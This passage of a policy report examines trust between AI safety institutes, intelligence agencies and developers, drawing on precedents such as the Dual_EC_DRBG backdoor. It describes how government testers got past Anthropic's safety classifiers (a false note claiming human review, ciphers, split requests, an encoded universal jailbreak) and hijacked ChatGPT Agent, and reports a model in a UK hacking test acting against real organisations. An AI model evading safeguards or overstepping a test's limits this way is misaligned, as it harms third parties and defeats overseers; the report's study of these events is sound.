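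Some trust came back. The decline was smaller among children born after mid-2012, perhaps because vaccinators had started involving religious leaders and showing parents religious rulings in favour of vaccines. The deans of twelve American schools of public health protested to President Obama in January 2013, and the CIA's director banned the operational use of vaccination programmes that August. The White House told the deans about the ban only in May 2014, in a letter described in Newswise's *White House Responds to Public Health Deans*. In an email from that month, later released by the CIA (2019), a spokesperson said the agency was publicising the policy to dispel a "canard" that militants had used to justify attacks on vaccinators, although the Abbottabad operation had made that claim partly true.

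### A random number standard at NIST

NIST, the American standards agency that now houses CAISI, also had a scandal over a standard it published in 2006 for generating random numbers, which computers need to make encryption keys. One of the standard's four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

A generator like this keeps a secret number, called its state, from which it calculates both its output and its next state. Dual_EC_DRBG did this with two points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, which the standard specified. sP means s copies of P added together, and nobody knows a practical way to work out s from P and sP. If the state is s, the output is most of the bits of the x-coordinate of sQ, and the next state is the x-coordinate of sP. Someone who sees only the output should not be able to predict what comes next.

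But whoever chose the points could have picked a secret number d and set P equal to dQ. That person can take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 bits the generator leaves out, and recover the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP,

which reveals the next state and therefore all the later outputs. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone, since they could show only that a backdoor was possible. NIST kept the method in the standard.

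In September 2013, newspapers reported from Edward Snowden's documents that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and The New York Times identified Dual_EC_DRBG as one of them. Within days NIST advised people to stop using it. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. NIST dropped the method from a draft revision in April 2014 and from the final standard in 2015. The NSA has never admitted to holding the secret number d, although Michael Wertheimer, its former director of research, called its continued support for the method after 2007 "regrettable". A backdoor is mathematically possible, and the leaked documents make it likely that the NSA had one, but d has not become public.

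Someone else also exploited the weakness. In 2015 Juniper, a maker of network equipment, discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers then found that the firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG with Juniper's own point Q, and that intruders had replaced Q in 2012, presumably with a point whose secret they knew. The structure of the backdoor was already there, so they only had to change Q.

NIST asked outside experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, to review how it had let this happen. They reported in July 2014 that NIST depended too heavily on the NSA's expertise. The law required NIST to consult the NSA, but the experts wanted it to hire enough cryptographers of its own to judge the advice and reject it when necessary. In 2016 NIST published a new account of its process that included openness and transparency as principles.

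Suspicion of the NSA lasted longer and spread to work in which nobody had found a backdoor. In 2013 the agency published two ciphers for small devices, Simon and Speck, which it wanted the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt. Delegates from several countries, including American allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel, worried that the NSA knew how to break the ciphers. They asked it to explain its design choices and found the answers inadequate. The NSA withdrew the weaker versions in 2017, but ISO's encryption experts rejected the rest in April 2018. Later that year, however, another ISO committee included both ciphers in standards for radio tags.

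NIST itself recovered better. Cryptographers from many countries entered its competition for encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and the competition produced its first three standards in 2024. NIST also chose Ascon, designed by a mainly Austrian team, for small devices. Some distrust remains. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein sued NIST for records of the NSA's part in the quantum competition, and China has begun to select its own algorithms, though it might well have done that anyway for the sake of self-reliance.

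NIST had an advantage that weapons inspectors lack. Anyone can study a published cipher and try to break it, so a cryptographer could accept a new NIST standard without believing what NIST said about the NSA.

### Software flaws in China

In these cases, intelligence agencies used another organisation's work, whereas China legally requires companies to give the state information that its agencies could use. Since September 2021, a regulation has required companies that sell software or network equipment in China to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The regulation also forbids anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker.

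The ministry can use these reports for defence, but a 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced a route by which the information also leaves the ministry. It goes from the ministry's database to China's computer emergency team, and then to the team's partners, which include a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the rule probably explained why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. Microsoft inferred this from the timing, and the hackers may simply have become more skilled.

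China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology expects to hear about software flaws first. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, one of the most serious flaws of recent years, and followed standard good practice by reporting it to the volunteers who maintained the affected software. The ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it as well.

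Since 2008, Microsoft has told selected security companies about flaws in its products shortly before it repairs them, so that they can protect their customers. These companies included at least a dozen from China, one of which Microsoft expelled in 2012 for leaking the code for an attack.

In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft named Chinese groups among those responsible. It had sent details of the flaws to members of the programme on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and the first known attacks came on 7 July, a day before it released a fix. The timing suggests a leak, though the hackers could also have found the flaws independently, and a Vietnamese researcher had already demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a competition in Berlin that May.

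Microsoft said in August that it was investigating, and had changed its rules without waiting for proof. Companies in countries that require them to report flaws to their governments would no longer receive sample attack code, only a general written description at the same time as the public fix. Microsoft withdrew the most dangerous item and left a safer exchange in place, much as the sharing model would predict. The restriction depended on the law that applied to a company, so a Chinese member that had never leaked anything lost the same access as one that had.

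### Nuclear laboratories after the Cold War

Rivals can keep cooperating despite extensive spying. In 1994, American nuclear weapons laboratories began working with their Russian and Chinese counterparts to prevent warhead accidents and theft of nuclear material. The scientists mostly shared procedures and general techniques, and agreed beforehand which subjects were off limits.

The Russian exchange on warhead safety lasted until 2005. In the year the exchange began, the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had sold the names of American agents to Moscow. In 2001 it arrested one of its own employees, Robert Hanssen, for spying for Russia, and Washington expelled about 50 Russian diplomats. The laboratories continued the exchange after both arrests and the expulsions. Wider work on securing Russian nuclear material continued until 2014, when relations collapsed over Crimea.

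The Chinese exchange ended in 1999. That May a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, accused China of stealing designs for American warheads and blamed poor security at the laboratories. Scholars at Stanford disputed much of the committee's evidence, but by then the programme was politically impossible. Chinese officials also had reason to stop, because NATO had just bombed their embassy in Belgrade. Some cooperation later resumed, and in 2016 the two countries opened a centre in Beijing to train people in nuclear security.

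Two differences may explain why the exchange with Russia outlived the one with China. Ames and Hanssen worked for intelligence and law enforcement agencies, so their spying did not cast suspicion on the scientists, whereas the Cox committee accused the laboratories that ran the exchange. And after the Soviet Union fell apart, both Washington and Moscow badly wanted to keep poorly guarded Russian nuclear material away from terrorists, while the United States had no comparable worry about China.

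### Comparing the cases

The table sets out the evidence and what happened afterwards.

| Case | Evidence of offensive use | What others withdrew | Did trust return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM in Iraq | US officials confirmed keeping intercepts; hidden antennas unconfirmed | Iraq had already barred inspectors; the Security Council replaced UNSCOM | Inspectors returned in 2002, under threat of war |
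| IAEA in Iran | Accusations without public proof | Access to the bombed sites and the enriched uranium | Not by November 2026 |
| CIA vaccination campaign | US government confirmed it | Many parents refused vaccines | Partly, for children born after mid-2012 |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Leaked documents and a demonstrated weakness; secret number never found | Users abandoned it; ISO experts rejected two other NSA ciphers | Largely in NIST, much less in the NSA |
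| China's rule on flaws | Documented route to an intelligence service; use inferred | Microsoft withheld attack code and early details | No sign of it in 2025 |
| US–Russian nuclear exchange | Serious spying, but not through the exchange | Little | Cooperation continued |

People's reactions depended more on what was at stake and whether they could check for themselves than on how good the evidence was. Iran shut out inspectors almost entirely on the weakest public evidence, while NIST regained most of its standing after some of the strongest. Iran risks being bombed again and cannot see what member governments do with the agency's reports, whereas a cryptographer who distrusts NIST can test its ciphers.

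The spying usually harmed others more than the agencies that did it. Pakistani children missed vaccinations, UNSCOM ceased to exist and NIST had to rebuild its reputation, but there is little sign that the CIA or the NSA suffered much. This supports the earlier argument that an offensive unit may go ahead with a diversion that does its country more harm than good.

The cases are also a biased sample, since all of them became known and most became famous. Agencies may have used other inspections for spying without anyone finding out, in which case no trust was lost. Historians also tend to remember the quarrels rather than the exchanges that continued quietly. The cases therefore give some evidence of what follows exposure, but not of how often inspections are used for spying or how often this is discovered.

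Some features of these cases closely match the situation of AI safety institutes. Specialists from the NSA or the Defense Department who join CAISI's tests have another employer, as UNSCOM's borrowed inspectors did. NIST once relied on the NSA for cryptography because the NSA had more experts, and CAISI, which has a small budget, could come to rely on the NSA to judge how well models can hack. A flaw in a model, like one in SharePoint, is most valuable in the days before the developer fixes it. The vaccination case suggests that a scandal at one institute could hurt others that had no part in it, especially if companies or rival governments already wanted a reason to refuse testing.

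These cases also differ from AI safety testing. Iraq and Iran faced inspectors backed by sanctions and military threats, while AI companies outside the EU mostly give institutes access voluntarily and can restrict it without risking a war. The companies also gain more from testing than Iraq did from inspections, because testers tell them what to fix. And Taliban preachers could exploit the fears of parents who had no way to check a vaccine, whereas developers and foreign institutes employ people who can judge technical claims.

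UNMOVIC's solution would be difficult to copy, because its inspectors could promise to take no instructions from any government, whereas an institute's staff work for one. NIST is a closer precedent, and it recovered by publishing its work so that outsiders could examine it. An AI safety institute can do that with its testing methods, but it has to keep reports on unreleased models and unrepaired flaws secret for a while, so outsiders have to take its word for who has read them.

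## Evaluation sharing and joint testing between allied institutes

The Network's members have tested models together three times, mostly with public tasks and models that anyone can download. The American and British institutes have worked together much more closely, looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards before the company released them. In September 2026, news broke that the White House had asked American developers to keep new models from British testers, and for a few weeks it was unclear whether the two institutes' collaboration would continue.

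### The three joint exercises

| Exercise | Led by | Models tested | Tasks | American role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, languages, invented details | Joint leader |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking | Comments on the hacking analysis |
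| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Four main models, all unnamed | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking | None |

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each member did. In the first exercise, the United States ran the general knowledge test in 14 languages, and Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. In the second, the United States only commented on one part of the analysis. Adan and colleagues rate the evidence for even that as weak, and the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list the United States as a participant. The other nine members ran the third exercise without the United States.

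None of these documents explains why. The Trump administration took office a few weeks before the second exercise came out, and the US institute received a new name and mission a month before the third, so a change of priorities is the simplest explanation. There is no sign that the other members excluded the Americans. The hacking tests in the third exercise used software that CAISI had published, and CAISI hosted the Network's meeting in San Diego that December.

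NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI participates in the network to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". Every member presumably looks after its own country's interests, but few would say so this bluntly in an announcement about measurement science.

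Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise by October 2026. The Network has spent much of the time since July 2025 agreeing on written guidance instead.

### What the test of agents found

The third exercise was the Network's largest. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks, in which two models acted as agents (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). Each agent received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools for jobs such as reading files. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent but contained hidden instructions to send the user's money or private data to a stranger, an attack known as agent hijacking. A few were innocent but easy to mishandle, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

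The better agent passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average, and the other passed about 23 percent. In the previous exercise, where models only answered in conversation, the best scores reached about 99 percent. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and tasks.

An agent could fail a task by doing harm, by refusing an innocent request or, in some tasks, by being unable to work the tools. About 30 percent of the innocent tasks in English went wrong because the agent was not capable enough or the test's own tools were faulty. The pass rate therefore mixes danger with incompetence, which can make an incompetent agent look safer than it is. For example, Canada's testers found that hidden instructions worked less often in Farsi than in English, apparently because the agents were worse at following them in Farsi. The testers expect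 the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

Two more models graded the agents' behaviour, and people then checked the grades. One model disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The models were usually too lenient. For example, when a task asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, both classed the request as harmless. This is a serious problem for institutes that hope to save time by using AI graders.

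Britain's AISI led the hacking tests, which it ran with the EU's AI Office and Australia. They gave two openly released models practice break-ins, in which the agent has to find text hidden in a computer system, and changed one setting at a time to see what affected the results. Most changes made little difference. Doubling one model's token limit barely improved its success rate, even though the model had reached the limit in about 81 percent of its failures on the harder set of challenges. The other model tended to end its attempts early.

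The agents had run into bugs in the test environment in 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. The report is also inconsistent about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. In the statistical analysis, higher temperatures made one model perform worse, but the closing recommendations list this as a weakness of the other model.

### Methods and sensitive findings

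Almost everything the Network has published from these exercises describes testing methods. Seah and colleagues say that the results were not the main point, and they withhold the names of the models, so a reader who learns that one agent is easy to hijack in Telugu doesn't know which company's agent to attack. Most of the tasks came from public collections. The testers did exchange full records of the agents' hacking attempts, but the models were freely available and the challenges were published.

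The clearest exception Adan and colleagues record is a hacking benchmark that France developed internally and contributed to the second exercise. The advice on budgets and settings could also help someone get more out of a hacking agent, but neither the benchmark nor the advice would expose any developer.

The Network's written guidance is just as cautious. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, completed July 2026) leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps someone carry out a task. These kinds of testing produce sensitive findings most often. The Network gives a more ordinary reason for leaving them out. It says automated tests are probably the first that new evaluators will run, and that it may cover the other kinds later.

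This is poor evidence of suspicion, although it fits the earlier prediction that suspicious partners keep exchanging methods but hold back weaknesses and incident reports. The Network began with a public model and harmless topics in 2024, before most of the events that might have worried its members, and the published record shows no earlier period when they shared more freely. Members may also share more in private than they publish.

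### American and British testers together

The American and British governments agreed in April 2024 that their institutes would test models jointly. That November, the institutes published their results for a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. They tested its knowledge of biology and its skill at hacking and software development, and both institutes got past its built-in safeguards with jailbreaks that were already public. They published a similar study of OpenAI's o1 in December.

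The two institutes later tested Anthropic's safeguards in more depth. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations with Claude and block dangerous material, such as help with biological weapons. In September 2025 the company described how testers from both institutes had attacked several versions of these classifiers. Anthropic had given the testers prototypes of its defences, versions of Claude with no protection, and the classifiers' running scores for each conversation, none of which an ordinary attacker would have.

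The testers got past the classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the exchange, a flaw Anthropic then fixed. The testers also hid harmful requests in ciphers or split them into innocent-looking pieces. Finally, they built a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different requests, by encoding the whole conversation so that the classifiers missed it. Anthropic decided that fixing this one trick would not be enough and redesigned the system in response.

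OpenAI gave a similar account the same month. CAISI had found a way to take control of the computer that ChatGPT Agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

These are the kind of safeguard weaknesses that country A's agency wanted to keep for a few months, but in each case the testers told the company. The repairs removed most of the weaknesses' value to an attacker. Both institutes still have the skill, along with the automated systems they built to improve a weak jailbreak step by step. Neither company reports that anyone has used these systems against a foreign developer, but both were describing a success that reflected well on everyone involved, and they might not know if it had happened.

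The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that a UK AISI team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute says it informs allied governments about new capabilities and risks, so some of what it learns reaches countries whose own institutes never see an unreleased model.

### The dispute over British access

In the first half of 2026 the US government began to control who could use the most advanced American models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (25 June 2026) reports that Anthropic had revoked access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a rare directive from the Commerce Department. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* calls the directive an export control order and links it to fears about the models' hacking abilities. This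 is probably the measure that Bloomberg later described as a ban on releasing Anthropic's latest models to any foreign national.

UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July, so the ban had either ended by then or made an exception for British testers. UK AISI gave the model a practice break-in and deliberately left it connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI published a report on 4 August and no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests.

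That month, Sandle of Reuters quoted a British minister as saying that UK AISI could test almost every frontier model before release. Then, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a limited group of approved organisations without giving it to UK AISI first. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that this caused concern within the British government.

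The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* points out that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before. Skipping the tests therefore looked at first like one company's decision about one model. But on 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior American official as saying the request was made "Because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, and that it was meant to make sure American systems were secure before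 partners received the models.

Anthropic had said Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the government to include international partners as soon as possible. This suggests the government had a say in the earlier decision too, although Anthropic declined to comment.

On 11 October, almost six weeks after Mythos 5.1 was released, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, described this as a sign of a softer attitude to international work on AI safety. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports.

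Cooperation resumed quickly, at least in public. On 23 October, Anthropic and UK AISI each published its own investigation of the July incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in a simulation and found that the model often convinced itself, for bad reasons, that its targets weren't real. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. UK AISI later tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release, as it reported in December.

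A suspicious partner should be more reluctant to share an incident report than anything else, yet this one became public in detail. That is probably because it describes a mistake in UK AISI's own test and how a model behaved, and doesn't reveal how Anthropic protects its servers from theft.

### Explanations for the American request

The official's explanation fits much of what happened. Mythos models are unusually good at finding flaws in software, so it makes sense to repair important American systems before more people gain access to the models. The government had also restricted access at home. In June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July it was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers. A request to wait for an American review could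 also end within weeks, once the review was over.

That reason only partly explains the request. UK AISI tests models and does not distribute them, so giving it a model adds little danger unless someone steals the model or it escapes control during a test. The July incident made the second possibility more plausible, but the official did not mention it. The request also reportedly covered models already on the market. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. If customers could already use these models, withholding them from UK AISI would have protected very little. The best defence of the request is that testers often receive versions without the usual safeguards, as UK AISI did with Mythos 5.

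National rivalry probably played some part. "Because they're American companies" is a claim about who comes first, and it would have made as much sense if every American system had already been secure. The government that tests a model first is also the first to learn what it can do. Commercial rivalry is a less convincing explanation because Britain has no developer comparable to OpenAI or Anthropic that would benefit from UK AISI's early access, and the restrictions also kept models from American companies.

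Some people saw hostility to foreign oversight. The American lawyer Preston Byrne wrote that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it were not "the global leader in censorship", though he was not speaking for the White House. Trump's repeated dismissal of calls for binding safety rules fits this explanation, as does the timing of the reversal. Two days earlier, his AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. If the administration was becoming more willing to accept oversight in general, it had less reason to object to Britain's.

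Fear of offensive use is the weakest explanation. It would mean the White House expected UK AISI to pass what it learned to GCHQ, and GCHQ to use it against American companies or networks. But the two countries' intelligence agencies are among the closest partners in the world. No official is reported to have raised such a worry, and the administration dropped its request without any reported promise from Britain about how it would use the findings.

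The delay could also have served offence, because whoever has a new hacking model first can find flaws in software used worldwide and exploit them before anyone else repairs them. The NSA has reportedly tried Mythos for its own purposes. An agency that wanted a head start would ask for the same delay as one that wanted to protect American hospitals. There is no evidence that anyone at the White House had offence in mind.

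The most likely explanation is a real concern about security combined with a belief that the United States should come first. The dispute is weak evidence about diversion, since the White House withheld models rather than findings, and nobody accused either institute of misusing anything. It is much better evidence of how far an institute depends on governments. UK AISI's agreements are with developers, who may have been willing to continue, but the request came from a White House office with which UK AISI had no agreement. Good relations with CAISI would not have helped much, because CAISI was not reported to have made the request and could hardly have overruled it.

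The experience could also affect what Britain shares. In the earlier model, Britain might tolerate a good deal of suspicion because it gains so much from access to American AI models. If that access can disappear without warning, Britain's expected gain from cooperation is smaller, and so is the risk it should accept. But it could equally share more in the hope of keeping the White House friendly.

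### The smaller members

The Network's joint tests can go on without the Americans, as they did in the third exercise. Continuing without Singapore and Britain would be much harder, because those two led parts of all three exercises and ran the main tests in the last two. Adan and colleagues found that Australia also ran tests in both of the later exercises, and that France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did so in the third. They found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, and Singapore ran them. Canada is rich, so money alone doesn't explain why some members ran models and others didn't. The documents don't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role.

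If the United States and Britain shared less, these smaller members would mostly lose early warning. Kenya cannot expect OpenAI to send it an unreleased model. It may hear about a dangerous new capability only from UK AISI, which can't warn Kenya about a model it hasn't seen. The smaller members would still have the published methods and software, which are useful but don't show what upcoming models can do.

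The larger institutes would also lose a check on their own results. The AI graders in the third exercise disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A British or American team that relied on automated grading in Kiswahili could easily publish a reassuring number that Kenya's testers would know was wrong.

Smaller members' trust in results from an institute that works closely with an intelligence agency would depend partly on whether they could check those results. In the third exercise, Australia, Japan and South Korea reviewed Singapore's grading of the English answers, and the review was useful even without any suspicion of Singapore. Checking is much harder when the model is closed and unreleased.

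Institutes can trust a partner's warning about a model more easily than a report that testing found no serious weakness. If CAISI warns Kenya that a model can be tricked into leaking bank details, Kenya can easily take precautions, and it can try the trick itself once the model is released. If CAISI reports no serious weakness, Kenya has to consider that the testers may have found one that another agency wanted kept secret. The same doubt applies to UK AISI because it works with GCHQ's cybersecurity centre. No member of the Network has publicly accused either institute of withholding findings in this way.

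Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that Britain could act as an "honest broker" in technical work on AI safety because it is not one of the two AI superpowers. A Kenyan official might well prefer a British assessment of an American model to an American one. The limits of that role became clear in the autumn of 2026, since Britain can assess an unreleased American model only when its developer and, in practice, the White House allow it.

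## What developers give to institutes and what they hold back

The White House could hold up British testing so easily because UK AISI has no legal right to access models. Outside the EU, developers choose what to share with an institute, and the large American ones have so far shared a great deal with their own government. Fear of spying could lead developers to share less, though it would affect American, French and Chinese companies very differently. No developer appears to have publicly cited intelligence use as a reason to refuse a test.

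### What CAISI receives

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had renegotiated its older partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

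Developers often send institutes a version of a model with weaker safeguards than customers will get, or none, because testers can't learn how much a model knows about nerve agents if it refuses every question about them. This version is the most dangerous if stolen, because a thief wouldn't need a jailbreak. Some companies also explain their defences, as Anthropic did when it gave American and British testers prototypes of its classifiers. Internal test results help an institute decide where to look. CAISI learned of the encryption weaknesses of 2026 because the companies found them in their own tests and reported them.

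Much less is public about security details and incident reports. NIST's announcement refers to information-sharing in general terms but does not mention break-ins at a developer or the defences around its servers. Companies may give CAISI such information privately.

Developers cooperate partly because they get free expertise. CAISI can bring in government weapons scientists whose knowledge is classified, and its testers find flaws that a company's own staff have missed, such as one that let them take over ChatGPT Agent's computer. Thurnherr adds that if institutes agree on common standards, companies are spared the effort of meeting different demands in each country.

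Companies also hope to avoid regulation. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in May the White House was considering an order to require government approval before a model's release. The order Trump signed in June ruled out compulsory licensing. Voluntary testing may have made this decision easier to justify, though the companies had other ways to lobby. The article also raises the possibility that large developers could use government tests to hold back open-source competitors.

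Developers also have a strong reason to keep the government's goodwill, because the same government that tests their models buys them and can restrict their sale. In spring 2026 about 50 organisations were using Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their software. When Anthropic proposed to add another 70, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both these users and the government.

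The administration did not disclose the details of the agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether an NSA specialist who joins a CAISI test may use the results for anything else. NIST's stated aims include helping the government understand "the state of international AI competition", which goes beyond making products safer.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In March 2026 Anthropic tried to stop the military from using Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The White House rejected any limits and banned the military from using it. According to Defense One, the Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to its systems. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The dispute was still going on in August.

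Although the NSA is part of the Defense Department, it obtained exceptions and kept testing Mythos, including for finding weaknesses in foreign networks. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of the separate dispute over export controls, but regained it when the administration lifted the restrictions.

The dispute is good evidence that an American developer will risk government business over how the government uses its model. It does little to show that developers fear diversion of their test results, because Anthropic objected to particular military uses of Claude and neither account describes it refusing a safety test. It would also be awkward for Anthropic to tell CAISI that the NSA might use test results to break into foreign networks when the NSA is already trying the model for that purpose.

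Anthropic was blacklisted after it said no to one part of the government, so other developers with similar worries about CAISI might prefer to keep them private.

### An American company with foreign customers

The NSA could use a flaw in an American developer's model to spy on the company's customers abroad, though the company has little reason to fear that the agency will sabotage it. If those customers suspect spying, the company can lose money even if none takes place.

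Suppose foreign customers pay a developer $1 billion a year, and news of the NSA's part in CAISI's tests drives away 5 percent of that business, or $50 million a year. Suppose also that CAISI's testers have a 20 percent chance each year of finding a flaw that would otherwise have cost the company $500 million. Testing is then worth an average of $100 million a year, and the company should continue unless it expects to lose more than 10 percent of its foreign business. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company might tolerate a fair amount of suspicion from foreign customers.

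Refusing the tests might not win back many customers, because American law already lets intelligence agencies demand foreigners' communications from American companies, whether or not CAISI is involved. A worried developer would probably do better to keep allowing the tests and negotiate the conditions, such as who may attend and how soon CAISI must report a flaw.

### An allied company such as Mistral

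Mistral has less to gain from CAISI than the five companies with announced agreements, because it has no agreement to protect. All five are American-owned (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet). Mistral may also have more to lose, since the NSA has no particular duty to defend a French company and some of Mistral's European customers could interest the agency as targets. If CAISI's advice were worth 2 units to Mistral and a flaw diverted to offensive use would do it 100 units of harm, Mistral should refuse to share once it put the chance of diversion above 2 percent.

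A developer wary of the US institute could go to the French institute or UK AISI instead, but findings might still reach Washington through the Network. Thurnherr warns that an institute could damage its relationship with a developer by sharing results with other members before a model's release. A careful company would therefore ask the institute to promise not to share anything without the company's consent. The company would have less room to bargain with the EU's AI Office, which can fine it for refusing a formal request.

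Suspicion of the United States could even help Mistral, which sells itself partly as a European alternative to American AI. Some customers might be pleased if it turned CAISI away. There is no sign that it has, and refusing would achieve little for its openly released models.

### A Chinese company that publishes its models

A Chinese developer of open-weight models can't prevent Americans from testing them. CAISI has continued to do so, comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on nine public benchmarks and an internal test of how well a model can rewrite programs in another programming language. Z.ai shared nothing privately with CAISI before the GLM-5.2 assessment, so offensive use would make future cooperation less likely rather than end an existing arrangement.

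A company that lets anyone download its model still knows things that the download doesn't reveal. Its safety reports could show which dangers it looked for, which tests the model failed and what it decided to release anyway. CAISI can repeat some of those tests, but it can't work out from the results how the company decided what to release.

Training details are even harder to replace. CAISI's tasks include looking for backdoors in foreign systems, and a backdoor can activate only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Testers could try millions of prompts without finding the phrase, but records of the training data would at least narrow the search. These records might also confirm or refute the American allegation that Chinese companies distilled Claude and GPT. A company that had done so would want to withhold the records even if it had no concerns about the NSA.

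The company can also decide how to respond when someone reports a flaw. It might fix its own online service and say nothing, which would protect its customers there but leave testers unsure whether the next version was safe. People who had downloaded the old version would keep using it. China's rule on reporting software flaws complicates any reply because it limits what companies may tell foreigners, though it is unclear whether the rule covers jailbreaks as well as ordinary bugs. CAISI also has reason to be cautious, since a flaw it reports to DeepSeek could reach Chinese intelligence through the ministry.

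Suspicion doesn't stop all disclosure. In September 2025, the same month CAISI published its unfavourable evaluation, DeepSeek described R1's training and safety tests in a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. Publishing in a famous journal impresses customers and potential hires, and DeepSeek could choose what to include. A company frightened enough of American testing could keep its next model closed, but it would lose users abroad who want to run it on their own machines.

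### The cryptography findings

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two advances in code-breaking that its researchers made with Mythos Preview. One is an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other is a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

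The companies handled their later findings very differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the mathematics and had always been there. They posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards that NIST had chosen to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

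The difference between July and December could reflect how serious the later findings were. Publishing an attack on the encryption that protects bank payments might cause harm, unlike publishing one on a cipher that nobody uses. The companies also expect that moving their own systems to the newer standards will take until the first half of 2027.

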